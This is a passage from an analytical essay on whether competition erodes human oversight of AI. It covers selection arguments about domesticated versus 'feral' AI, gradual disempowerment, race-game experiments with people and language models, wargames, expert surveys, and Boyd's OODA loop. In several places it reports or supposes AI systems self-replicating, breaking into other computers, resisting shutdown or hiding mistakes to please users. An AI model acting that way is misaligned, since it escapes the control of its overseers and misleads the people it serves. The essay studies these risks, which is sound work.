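The industrial disasters they cite resemble race models more than selection. Ford sold the Pinto knowing that its fuel tank could explode in a collision, and Boeing rushed out the 737 Max to compete with Airbus. Two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. In both cases managers cut safety under pressure, but neither case shows careful manufacturers going out of business.

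Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later co-wrote one of the race models, had already proposed a more general theory in 2015, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. It addresses an old dispute between determinists, who think that technology develops partly by its own logic and shapes society, and constructivists, who think that social groups shape technology. The theory describes a mechanism that would make the determinists right in some circumstances. People may try many combinations of technologies and institutions, but military and economic competition limits which ones last. For example, a state that rejects a decisive weapon might lose its independence, and its way of doing things would disappear whatever its other merits.

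Dafoe doesn't claim that this always happens. He treats his theory as a special case of "sociotechnical selectionism", a broader theory that also allows for constructivist accounts. Each kind of account can be right within limits that depend mostly on the scale of analysis. Within one company over a few years, personalities and politics may determine whether people review an AI's work. Across many competing states over several generations, choices that cost a state wealth or military power are less likely to last.

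Dafoe's theory therefore does little to support a chief executive who says the company has to stop reviewing its AI this year. It supports a long-run prediction, and only if reviewing reduces a company's power and competition stays strong enough to penalize that loss.

### How long selection takes

An invented example, not taken from any of these authors, gives an idea of how long the long run might be. Suppose some organisations have people review AI decisions, others don't, and none of them switches. Those without review grow faster by a continuously compounded rate r a year. After t years, the ratio of reviewing to non-reviewing organisations, measured by size, has shrunk by a factor of e^(rt).

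If 90% review at the start, the ratio of those that review to those that don't is 9 to 1. When only 10% review, the ratio is 1 to 9, which is 81 times smaller. The fall from 90% to 10% takes (ln 81)/r years, or about 4.4/r.

The same r can describe the effect of war. If a great war every 50 years destroyed half of the states that keep review and none of the others, r would average (ln 2)/50, or about 0.014 per year.

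| What favours organisations without review | r | Years for the reviewing share to fall from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A war every 50 years that destroys half of the reviewing states | 0.014 | 317 |
| A war every 50 years that destroys nine tenths of them | 0.046 | 95 |
| A small constant advantage in the market | 0.02 | 220 |
| A larger constant advantage in the market | 0.1 | 44 |
| An extreme constant advantage in the market | 1 | 4.4 |

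A small but permanent market advantage can therefore have a larger effect than a war that destroys half of the careful states every 50 years. Contrary to the usual comparison, selection can work faster on companies than on states, even though a defeat in war is far worse than losing customers. Selection can also be fast within a long war, where slow units may suffer losses every week, but it lasts only as long as the fighting. An r of 1 is hard to imagine outside a very young industry, because organisations without review would have to grow by a factor of 2.7 each year relative to the rest.

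Copying can also make human review less common, even if no organisation shrinks. Managers may adopt the whole way of working of a successful competitor that has no human review, and so drop their own without ever discussing it. Armies copy each other in peacetime too, but they can only guess which practices will win the next war, whereas a company can look at last quarter's sales.

The calculation also assumes that working without review never ruins a company. If unreviewed companies grow faster by 0.1 a year, but about one in ten collapses each year because of a mistake that a reviewer would have caught, their advantage disappears. If more than that collapse, review becomes more common.

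Only harm to the careless organisation itself has this effect. A disaster that shrinks every organisation by the same proportion leaves r unchanged. Even the teams in the 2013 race model had some reason to avoid a shared disaster, but selection creates no pressure against one unless people foresee it and act.

### Breeding and wild evolution

Most of the published criticism of Hendrycks is about selfish AIs. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs differ, they inherit traits, and some have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. They accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions, because he defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding and then draws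 a conclusion that holds for blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces.

Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In typical wild evolution, changes are small and random, traits come from one or two parents, and nobody plans the outcome. AI developers make large deliberate changes, borrow ideas from competitors and decide which systems to release. They think this last difference matters most. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich call AI systems "domesticated" as long as people control their reproduction.

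A domesticated system can still be dangerous. An army that keeps developing whichever weapon kills most effectively will get very lethal weapons, just as some breeders have produced fighting dogs. Such weapons would be dangerous because of what the army wanted, even if they had no interests of their own.

Boudry and Friederich concede that selection could favour AIs that resist being switched off if AIs "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision, and compete for computing power and money over many generations. They agree with Hendrycks that this would be a grave danger. They add that even then, evolution might not be blind, because very intelligent AIs might plan their own. This is limited comfort, because the AIs would choose by their own criteria and not people's.

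In 2026, the virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry addressed this question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their abstract, which The Living Library reproduced, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. This distinction is similar to the one between domesticated and feral AI, but Müller and his co-authors think AI is closer to crossing that line.

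Boudry disagreed in an essay that Quillette published in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. They disagreed, for example, about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the more successful versions produce further ones. The three scientists saw it as a step towards an ecosystem. In his own version of the essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replied that success in that system means doing well on coding tests that people chose.

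Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had also objected that no central breeder controls AI. Anyone can copy and modify a model once its developer publishes it, and users, hobbyists and attackers may all want different traits. Boudry argues that selection by many people is still breeding, since thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced the crops and dogs of the past. In Boudry's view, this variety of preferences makes it less likely that every lineage will end up selfish.

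They had a better objection about what breeders select for. The colour of an animal's fur or the taste of its milk doesn't affect how well a farmer can control it. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could make a system harder to control. Boudry answered that developers have spent decades selecting chess programs for strength, and that the programs are no harder to control now that they beat every grandmaster. But chess is weak evidence about agents that write code and use other computers, because they have many more ways to escape correction than a program that can only choose moves.

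In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added in *Reply to Boudry* that people can test a complex AI only by watching how it behaves, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledged that this behaviour had not evolved, but thought it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

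In a further response, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry observed that breeders had always worked without understanding the genes behind the traits they chose. He nevertheless endorsed a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. He had already written that feral AIs would probably appear some day, but he expected an endless contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, not the end of the world. The two sides now disagree mainly about how soon feral AI might appear and how much damage it would do. A government acting on their distinction would also need a way to tell when a system had crossed the line, and *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable thresholds.

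### The demand for a model

In an April 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks relied on verbal arguments to put the chance of doom above 80%, although biologists and economists routinely model such processes. He wanted to see a model with two assumptions.

Cowen expected AIs to evolve to please people, at least for a while, because people will copy and recommend the ones they like, and few want to hire a ruthless assistant. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that selection favours selfish AIs, but an AI can please its user by hiding its mistakes. Hendrycks had already listed appearing useful as a trait that helps an AI spread. Whether selection favours honest AIs or ones that hide their mistakes depends on how often users discover that they have been misled, which depends on oversight.

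Second, people can use principal–agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to its results because the employer can't watch everything it does. Cowen thought these contracts might work very well if AIs don't mind risk. If AIs dislike risk, they would do less than they should but still a fair amount, and people would stop investing in AIs that did nothing useful. The idea assumes that an AI values its reward and that its employer can measure the results. Measuring results is hard when the work is too complex to check.

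Researchers have since begun to build evolutionary models of AI. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three processes: selection among existing models or agents, inheritance of learned improvements by later systems, and a search for better versions in which AI agents decide where to look. All three could spread a trait, but human developers have the least say in the third.

### Less oversight with obedient AIs

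Even if Boudry is right that every AI will stay domesticated, the companies that breed them are still under selection because they compete for customers. A company that pays someone to check each decision has higher costs or slower service, so customers may choose a cheaper or faster competitor and be happy with its AI. Selection can therefore reduce oversight even if no AI is selfish. Even Cowen's pleasing AIs could speed this up, because people tend not to check an assistant they like.

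Boudry and Friederich's best reply to this draws on the history of other technologies. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators set standards and accidents are expensive. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. In that case, selection removed the less careful competitor. In the invented illustration, this pressure from passengers, regulators and courts would make r negative.

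Their other example, nuclear power, is less reassuring. It has also become very safe, but they report that some analysts think excessive safety rules have held back its growth. If those analysts are right, a closely supervised technology lost ground to fossil fuels, which kill more people for the same amount of energy. Under a selection argument, this is the expected result when the penalty for causing harm is too small.

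Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that regulators may find AI harder to manage than aircraft or reactors. AI has far more uses, so it can fail in more ways, and engineers understand less about how it works. An army in battle has even fewer of aviation's protections, since it has no regulator above it and no passengers who can switch to a safer competitor.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, is the fullest account of how people could lose control without selfish AIs. It argues that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if elections and laws stay the same. Competition would drive the change, because a company or state that kept people in roles machines do better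 would fall behind. This could happen without any AI seeking power and without a sudden jump in AI ability.

This loss is broader than the end of human review, because people could no longer correct the institutions that decide whether to have review. The process could also speed itself up, because voters and regulators would have less influence over an economy that no longer needed their work, and they currently keep r low by making careless companies pay for harm. Similarly, a government with automated police would not have to worry that its officers might refuse to fire on a crowd.

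The forecast in Kulveit et al. depends on AI being able to replace people in most of the economy and the state. Competition can start selecting for less oversight much earlier, when AI systems still need a person to catch their mistakes, as long as those mistakes cost the company less than the person does.

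## Experiments and surveys: how people act when a rival may get ahead

Race models and selection arguments rest on assumptions about what people do when a rival might overtake them. Researchers have tested those assumptions by paying volunteers to race each other, running wargames with autonomous weapons, and surveying the public and AI experts.

### A race between two players

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and paired them as rival companies in a "technological race". The instructions didn't mention AI. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's past moves, earnings, risk and progress.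 Each race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so the expected length was nine rounds.

In every round, players earned units worth two pence each. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Unsafe therefore paid 1.4 units more whatever the rival did. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, or £2, and tied players got 50 each.

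A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, but the loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance.

These rules make Unsafe tempting even in the 90% group. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each gets 59 units. If one player chooses Unsafe once and the other always chooses Safe, the first player wins the prize with a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected payoff of about 99 units. But if both choose Unsafe throughout, each can expect fewer than 7 units.

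Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six coin-flip gambles, didn't predict how often they chose it. Both results contradicted predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered before collecting any data. They had expected safer play in the 90% group, and they had expected attitudes to risk to predict how often players chose Unsafe.

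The researchers added the 10% group after players didn't behave as their model had predicted. This group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. One figure caption in the paper reverses the difference. The comparison is weak because the groups played in different months and came from different populations. South Africans made up 23% of the 60% group, 43% of the 90% group and 69% of the 10% group. The differences between the groups were not significant in regressions that adjusted for age, sex, nationality and risk attitude.

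### Copying a rival

The remaining findings are exploratory. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns after their predictions failed, which makes it more likely that some of those patterns are due to chance. Their main regressions cover 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onwards.

The clearest pattern is that players tended to copy their rival's last move. In the two fullest versions of the analysis, the coefficients on a rival's Unsafe move are 0.64 and 0.61. So when a player had just chosen Safe and was in an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That increase would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

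The preregistered type of model gives a weaker result, with a coefficient of 0.28 and a p-value of 0.057, just short of the usual threshold for significance. This model gives each pair its own baseline, so the weaker result may mean that some of the apparent copying in the main analysis came from pairs who played riskily throughout. But early retaliation could have made those pairs play riskily, so it isn't obvious which estimate is better.

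Players were also more likely to choose Safe after a rival had done so, which suggests that copying can spread caution as well as risk. This result fits the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing and pacing can each be self-sustaining, at least as well as it fits the claim that competition forces everyone to take risks.

### Falling behind

The evidence is thin for the stronger claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. In one of the two full versions of the analysis, being ahead is associated with fewer Unsafe choices (p = 0.048). In the other, which leaves out each player's first move, the effect is not significant (p = 0.113).

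Even the significant result applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. That can't have been the usual case, since players chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall. Adding up the coefficients in the same version gives a different picture for the other cases:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | 26% lower |
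| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | 19% higher |
| Both players chose Unsafe | 23% higher |

Among players who had just taken a risk, those who were ahead were more likely to take another. In a simpler analysis that leaves out the previous round's combination of moves, leaders chose Unsafe slightly more often overall, but the difference was not significant.

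These data could still hide a real effect of falling behind. Unsafe moves are faster, so people who like taking risks tend to end up in front, which makes leaders look reckless. A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading their results as the effect of one round on the next, which is hard to reconcile with the causal word "drives".

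If laggards do take more risks, it may be because they have nothing to lose rather than because they fear losing. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could safely collect the extra 1.4 units for each Unsafe move. The weak teams in the 2013 race model take risks for the same reason. A real company that comes second can still harm its customers and have to pay for it, so it has less reason to take such risks.

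The main advantage of such a game is that researchers know exactly what each choice pays, which they rarely know about a company. But every player in this experiment had a rival, so it can't show that competition made anyone less careful. People might have chosen Unsafe just as often without one, because it paid more in every round. The players also had only a few pounds at stake, no regulator or customers to answer to, and no way to make an agreement. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it.

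### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the same game, each racing against itself. They then looked for the piece of information that best predicted a player's next choice.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
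| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| Humans | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

The predictions were weak for some players, and for the humans they were only a little better than guessing. The overall rates also don't show how differently the models played. For example, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices hardly depended on what its rival had just done.

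Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model gives similar results at its main setting, where players copy whichever strategies earn more. It predicts 99% Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People, however, barely changed their behaviour between 60% and 90%. A race model can therefore describe the incentives correctly and still predict people's behaviour poorly.

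Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five copies of two OpenAI models. Adding players didn't steadily increase risk-taking. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%. These runs can't show whether more rivals mean more danger, because the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

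The instructions given to a model mattered far more. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive, with six levels from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the most cautious description to the most risk-tolerant raised Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. People's own attitudes to risk had made almost no difference. If companies let AI agents make competitive decisions, how hard those companies race could depend on which model they use and on a single line of its instructions.

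It's unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move changes the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. The seven may do better, but this test gives no direct evidence about them. The study also isn't an independent check on the human experiment, because Fernández Domingos and Han worked on both.

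### Machine speed in a wargame

Players in the race game had up to two minutes for each decision. Wargames can come closer to the time pressure of battle. Yuna Wong and her co-authors ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In the scenario, China faced the United States, Japan and South Korea, and all four had autonomous systems, as Wong described in the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020).

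The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. This counts against the competitive-necessity argument, because a country gains little from responding first if its response starts a larger war than it wanted. Wong and her co-authors also thought machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting an opponent's signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show how determined they were. A government that lets its machines respond without approval can't easily back down, and a rival that knows this may decide to retreat. This reason for giving up control has nothing to do with reaction time, so a commander who wants to frighten an opponent might remove human approval even with days to review each decision.

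However, RAND also reported from the same game that crewed systems may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones, so a country that wants to look committed may have a reason to keep its people in place. Still, players might not see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment to an ally.

A single wargame can reveal a possibility its designers hadn't considered, such as using autonomy settings as a signal, but not how likely that possibility is. Other players might have acted differently, and the outcome depends partly on the designers' assumptions about how autonomous systems behave. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players managed a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. The players avoided war, which surprised League and Dawson. The games differed too much for this result to refute RAND's, but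 it is a reason not to treat either outcome as typical.

Researchers can learn more by running many games and randomly varying one condition. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used this design for a set of crisis games in 2023. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* explains that the games varied what experienced players knew about a rival's AI. If players who know more behave differently, random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the difference to the information rather than to the players' personalities.

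### What people believe about rivals

In the race game, players could see exactly how far ahead or behind they were. Governments and companies often have to guess, and a mistaken belief that a rival is ahead creates the same pressure as a correct one, as it did in the missile race of the late 1950s. Surveys can measure these beliefs, and survey experiments can test what happens when they change.

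The political scientist Michael Horowitz published an experiment in 2016 on American public opinion about autonomous weapons. Support for developing them rose when people considered that other countries or armed groups might do so. Public opposition therefore depends partly on what people think rivals might do, and a government that wants these weapons could weaken it by pointing to a rival's programme, whether or not that programme exists.

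The experiment is good evidence that beliefs about rivals can change what people say they support. It's much weaker evidence about what governments will do, since the public doesn't buy weapons or write the rules for using them. Survey respondents also face no consequences if the weapon later attacks the wrong target.

AI specialists are closer to these decisions than the general public is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years and rated the severity of only those they knew about.

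One of these risks was "competitive dynamics", which the survey defined as AI developers or states racing for advantage and so becoming more likely to release unsafe systems. Assuming companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts rated its severity at an average of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

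The one-in-six figure is the chance of any catastrophe, including more than $100 billion in financial losses or severe damage to democracy, not just more than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists in a risk may worry about it more than others do, and that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. When the whole panel chose its three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices.

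The survey also can't show whether competition makes AI less safe, because its definition already included that effect, and experts were judging how much harm would follow. The definition covered both companies and states, so the experts' answers don't show which they thought was under more pressure.

The experts also rated the risks in a future where organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. These ratings bear more directly on whether the pressure is unavoidable. With such efforts, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics at 7%, less than half their original figure. For dangerous capabilities, their estimate fell from 21.5% to 12%.

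This seems to suggest that the experts thought fairly ordinary measures could make an AI race much less dangerous, which would count against the competitive-necessity argument. But Saeri and colleagues left the measures vague, so different experts may have imagined very different policies. The experts also had to assume that companies and governments would make the effort, so someone who believes that rivals can't risk slowing down could accept the 7% figure and still doubt that anyone would act.

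## Does the faster decision cycle win? Air combat, ground war and business

The rules of the race game made whoever had moved furthest the winner, but war and business have no such rule. The first condition of the military argument, that faster action wins, therefore needs separate evidence. People who make this claim usually cite John Boyd, the American fighter pilot who developed the OODA loop.

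Boyd gave more than 1,500 briefings but published nothing formally in his lifetime, so most people know his ideas from other people's summaries. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) contains transcripts of several briefings, in which his argument is more complicated than the slogan that the faster loop wins.

### From test flights to a theory of war

In the early 1980s, Boyd wrote in the margin of a critique that the loop came from the development and test flights of two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and YF-17. He denied that it came from Korea. The usual story starts in the Korean War, where American F-86 Sabres supposedly shot down ten Soviet-built MiG-15s for every Sabre they lost.

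Boyd described those tests to a class of Marine officers in 1989. Several teams had computer simulations of air combat, and he made each team name the better aircraft before anyone ran the flight data. Some predictions were wrong. The simulations had left out how quickly a pilot could switch from one manoeuvre to another.

Boyd called these switches "fast transients". *Fast transients?* (2010) traces the term to an August 1976 briefing in which he asked for a fighter that could both lose and gain energy (height and speed) more quickly than its opponent while out-turning it. Until about the late 1960s, designers had concentrated on gaining energy.

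He then used the same idea to explain air combat in the Korean War. The MiG climbed, accelerated and mostly turned better than the Sabre. But the Sabre's bubble canopy gave its pilot a wider view, and its hydraulic controls let him switch quickly from one turn to another. A MiG pilot who followed too slowly could end up in front of the Sabre's guns.

### Why orientation came first

Boyd thought every person and organisation in a conflict goes through four steps.

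1. Observation takes in events, outside information and the results of earlier actions.
2. Orientation turns these into a picture of what is going on. It depends on inherited traits, culture, experience and new information, and on a person's ability to take old ideas apart and recombine them.
3. Decision picks a response, which Boyd treated as a hypothesis.
4. Action tests the hypothesis, and its results feed back into observation.

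Two more links run directly from orientation, one to observation and one to action. A trained pilot knows where to look and may respond to what he sees without a conscious decision. This is why Boyd called orientation the most important part of the loop. An error there spoils the other three steps, however quickly they follow. In 1989 he still described the loop as a plain sequence. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he worked out the full diagram only in the 1990s, after many drafts.

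By then a simplified version of Boyd's idea had spread. The Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, quoted in *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*, credits him with the claim that whichever side consistently completes the cycle faster gains an advantage that grows with each cycle. The OODA loop also underpins the Pentagon's plans for linking command and control across all the armed services, according to *Colonel John Boyds Thoughts on Disruption*. INFORMS (2010), an association of operations researchers, called "the shorter OODA loop always wins" an oversimplification of Boyd's work.

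Boyd was partly responsible for the oversimplification, because he often told audiences to operate at a faster tempo than their adversary. But when one of the Marines said this didn't require acting first, Boyd agreed. He said he could be slow as long as he slowed his opponent down even more. His example was the guerrillas in Vietnam, who moved slowly while American forces blundered about in confusion. A side can therefore seek a relative advantage in speed without removing its own people from decisions, for example by hiding, deceiving the enemy or cutting the enemy's communications.

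### What speed is worth in a dogfight

Suppose a pilot reverses his turn every four seconds, and his pursuer needs five seconds to notice each turn and follow it. If the pursuer deals with every turn in order, he falls another second behind with each one, so he completes the fourth turn four seconds after the pilot has left it. *Warfighting* describes this growing advantage.

The gap grows only because the pursuer follows every turn. If he ignores the old turns and looks afresh each time, he acts on a picture that is always five seconds old. He is still at a disadvantage, but it doesn't grow. For the gap to widen, the faster pilot also has to confuse his opponent, which Boyd repeatedly told his audiences to do.

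A duel between two aircraft suits the theory unusually well. Each pilot has one opponent to watch, sees the result of every move at once, has seconds to respond and may not survive a mistake. But Korea is weaker evidence for the value of speed than Boyd's followers believed. Robinson, in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, reports that later historians have lowered the ten-to-one kill ratio, which he traces to wartime propaganda. One put it at 8.2 to 1, two others at about 5.8 to 1, and a fourth at no more than 1.5 to 1. Some MiG losses also had nothing to do with a pilot falling behind in a dogfight. Some MiGs crashed because a design flaw sent them into a spin at very high speed, and Sabres caught others while they were taking off or landing.

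The 5.8 estimate, by Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson, is an average of two different results. Against two elite Soviet divisions, the Sabres shot down only 1.4 MiGs for each loss, but against all other MiG units they shot down 9.1. Both groups flew MiG-15s, so the Sabre's canopy and hydraulic controls can't explain a difference that large. The MiG pilots' training and experience probably explain much of it, though tactics and numbers also changed during the war. In Boyd's terms, the better-oriented MiG pilots nearly cancelled the Sabre's advantage in speed.

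Erich Hartmann, the most successful fighter pilot in history, was credited with 352 victories for Germany in the Second World War and avoided dogfights almost entirely. Like the OODA loop, his method had four steps: see, decide, attack, break away. If an enemy had noticed him, he took what he called a "coffee break" and waited for a better chance. He won by choosing his moment, even though that meant giving up many chances to act quickly. Robinson, who tells Hartmann's story in a companion article, still considers the OODA loop useful.

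### Does an army have a loop?

In his book *The Human Face of War*, the British Army officer Jim Storr objected to applying the loop to ground war. If a division takes at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out, a full cycle would take at least 36 hours, yet real divisions react much faster than that. They keep observing while they act, and their commanders decide when events call for it. Storr concluded that there is no loop, and that trying to get inside the enemy's is a mistake.

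Beakley, in *Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop*, answered Storr by going back to how Boyd had developed the idea. Osinga, a former Dutch F-16 pilot and professor of war studies, replies more usefully that Boyd never thought an army had a single loop. In Boyd's account of blitzkrieg, each unit has its own cycle, and small units go through theirs quickly within the slower rhythm of the larger formation.

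This defends Boyd against Storr's arithmetic, but it also weakens the slogan, because if an army contains hundreds of loops, "the faster loop" no longer refers to any one thing. A tank company that can attack within an hour gains little from its speed if its corps needs three days to bring up fuel. Osinga accepts the narrow, speed-based reading only for tactics. At higher levels, he says, Boyd's main theme was adaptation, meaning a side's ability to keep learning while its opponent loses that ability.

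Most of the features that make speed valuable in a duel are missing from a campaign. A general faces many opponents and allies at once. He may wait days to find out whether an attack worked, and the first reports are often wrong. Few single decisions are fatal, and factories, reserves and political support can matter more than any one decision. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* therefore proposes a different cycle for strategists that begins with discovering the problem and designing an approach to it before deciding anything.

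Even the air war over Korea looks different at this level. Robinson notes that the MiGs' job was to stop American bombers, so their pilots had little reason to fight Sabres. China also rotated its air units through the war to give as many pilots as possible some combat experience, and accepted losses to do so. China entered the 1950s with a small force of trainees and had a large jet air force within four years.

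### France in 1940 and the Soviet Union in 1941

The German invasion of France in 1940 is the best evidence for the value of tempo. French commanders expected the Germans to need more than a week to reach the river Meuse and bring up enough artillery to cross it. The Germans used aircraft in place of much of the artillery and crossed near Sedan on 13 May, the fourth day of the offensive. The French did not counterattack there until the next morning, when German tanks were already over the river. On 20 May the Germans reached the Channel coast and cut off the strongest Allied armies, which had advanced into Belgium. France signed an armistice a month later.

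Boyd notes in his slides on the campaign that the Germans had fewer forces than the Allies before the first phase and more before the second. Speed had given the Germans the numerical advantage, and France had no time to undo this.

But slow decisions were only part of the French problem, because the high command had also misjudged where the main attack would come. If it had carried out its original plan more quickly, its best troops would have been deeper in Belgium when the Germans cut them off. The German leadership wasn't consistently fast either. It halted its tanks twice, and the second halt helped more than 300,000 Allied soldiers escape from Dunkirk.

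Historians disagree about how well Boyd understood such campaigns. In *The Blind Strategist* (2021), Robinson accused him of trusting German generals who had reasons to flatter themselves, and of ignoring evidence against his theory. Brown replied in a review that Robinson had himself misused history. The account of what happened at Sedan doesn't depend on the generals' memoirs, but the idea that a deliberate German doctrine of speed produced those events may depend on them. The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser has argued that much of the success was improvised.

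A year later Germany tried to repeat it. Its army invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, again moved much faster than its opponent, and took hundreds of thousands of prisoners. On 11 August Franz Halder, chief of the army's general staff, wrote in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. German supplies fell behind, partly because Soviet railways used a different gauge. The army got close to Moscow by December, when a Soviet counterattack drove it back. Germany later lost the war.

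The Soviet command decided badly and slowly that summer, but it had the space and troops to survive its mistakes. Moscow lay roughly 1,000 kilometres from the frontier, about four times as far as the Germans had driven from Sedan to the sea, and new Soviet divisions kept arriving. The Germans decided quickly, but from a false picture of the enemy. Speed won in France because one breakthrough could finish the campaign before the French corrected their mistake. In the Soviet Union the slower side survived long enough to learn, so the third condition of the military argument, that a side which falls behind cannot recover, failed along with the first.

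### Fast companies

Business borrowed Boyd's loop in its simple form. *The OODA Loop and Lean* describes a 1989 briefing at the aircraft maker Lockheed, where Boyd's associate Chet Richards drew the loop as four words in a circle. Lockheed was then using a similar-looking cycle from quality control called plan–do–check–act.

George Stalk of the Boston Consulting Group made the best-known case for speed in business in *Time: The Next Source of Competitive Advantage* (1988). In the early 1980s, Yamaha tried to overtake Honda as the world's largest motorcycle maker. Over the next 18 months, Honda introduced or replaced 113 models and Yamaha managed 37, after which Yamaha gave up. Honda had also cut prices and advertised heavily, so speed wasn't the only reason it won. Honda sped up development, but people still chose and tested the motorcycles.

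In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), Kathleen Eisenhardt studied how eight microcomputer companies made major decisions. The faster companies took between six weeks and four months over a decision, and the slower ones took between six and 18 months. The faster companies also performed better, but their managers used more information, especially current information, and compared more alternatives than managers at the slower companies. They probably decided faster because they were better oriented.

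Eight companies are too few to estimate an effect size reliably. In *Strategic Decision Speed and Firm Performance* (2003), Robert Baum and Stefan Wally used data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000. They found that companies that decided faster later had higher growth and profits.

Good performance may cause fast decisions, rather than the other way round. A profitable company can decide quickly because it has cash, good information and few internal quarrels, while a failing one argues about what to cut. Baum and Wally measured performance after they measured speed, so the performance they recorded can't have caused the speed. But a lasting advantage, such as an able management team, could still produce both quick decisions and growth. To separate the effect of speed from the effect of such an advantage, researchers would have to slow down some companies at random, and no company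 is likely to agree to that.

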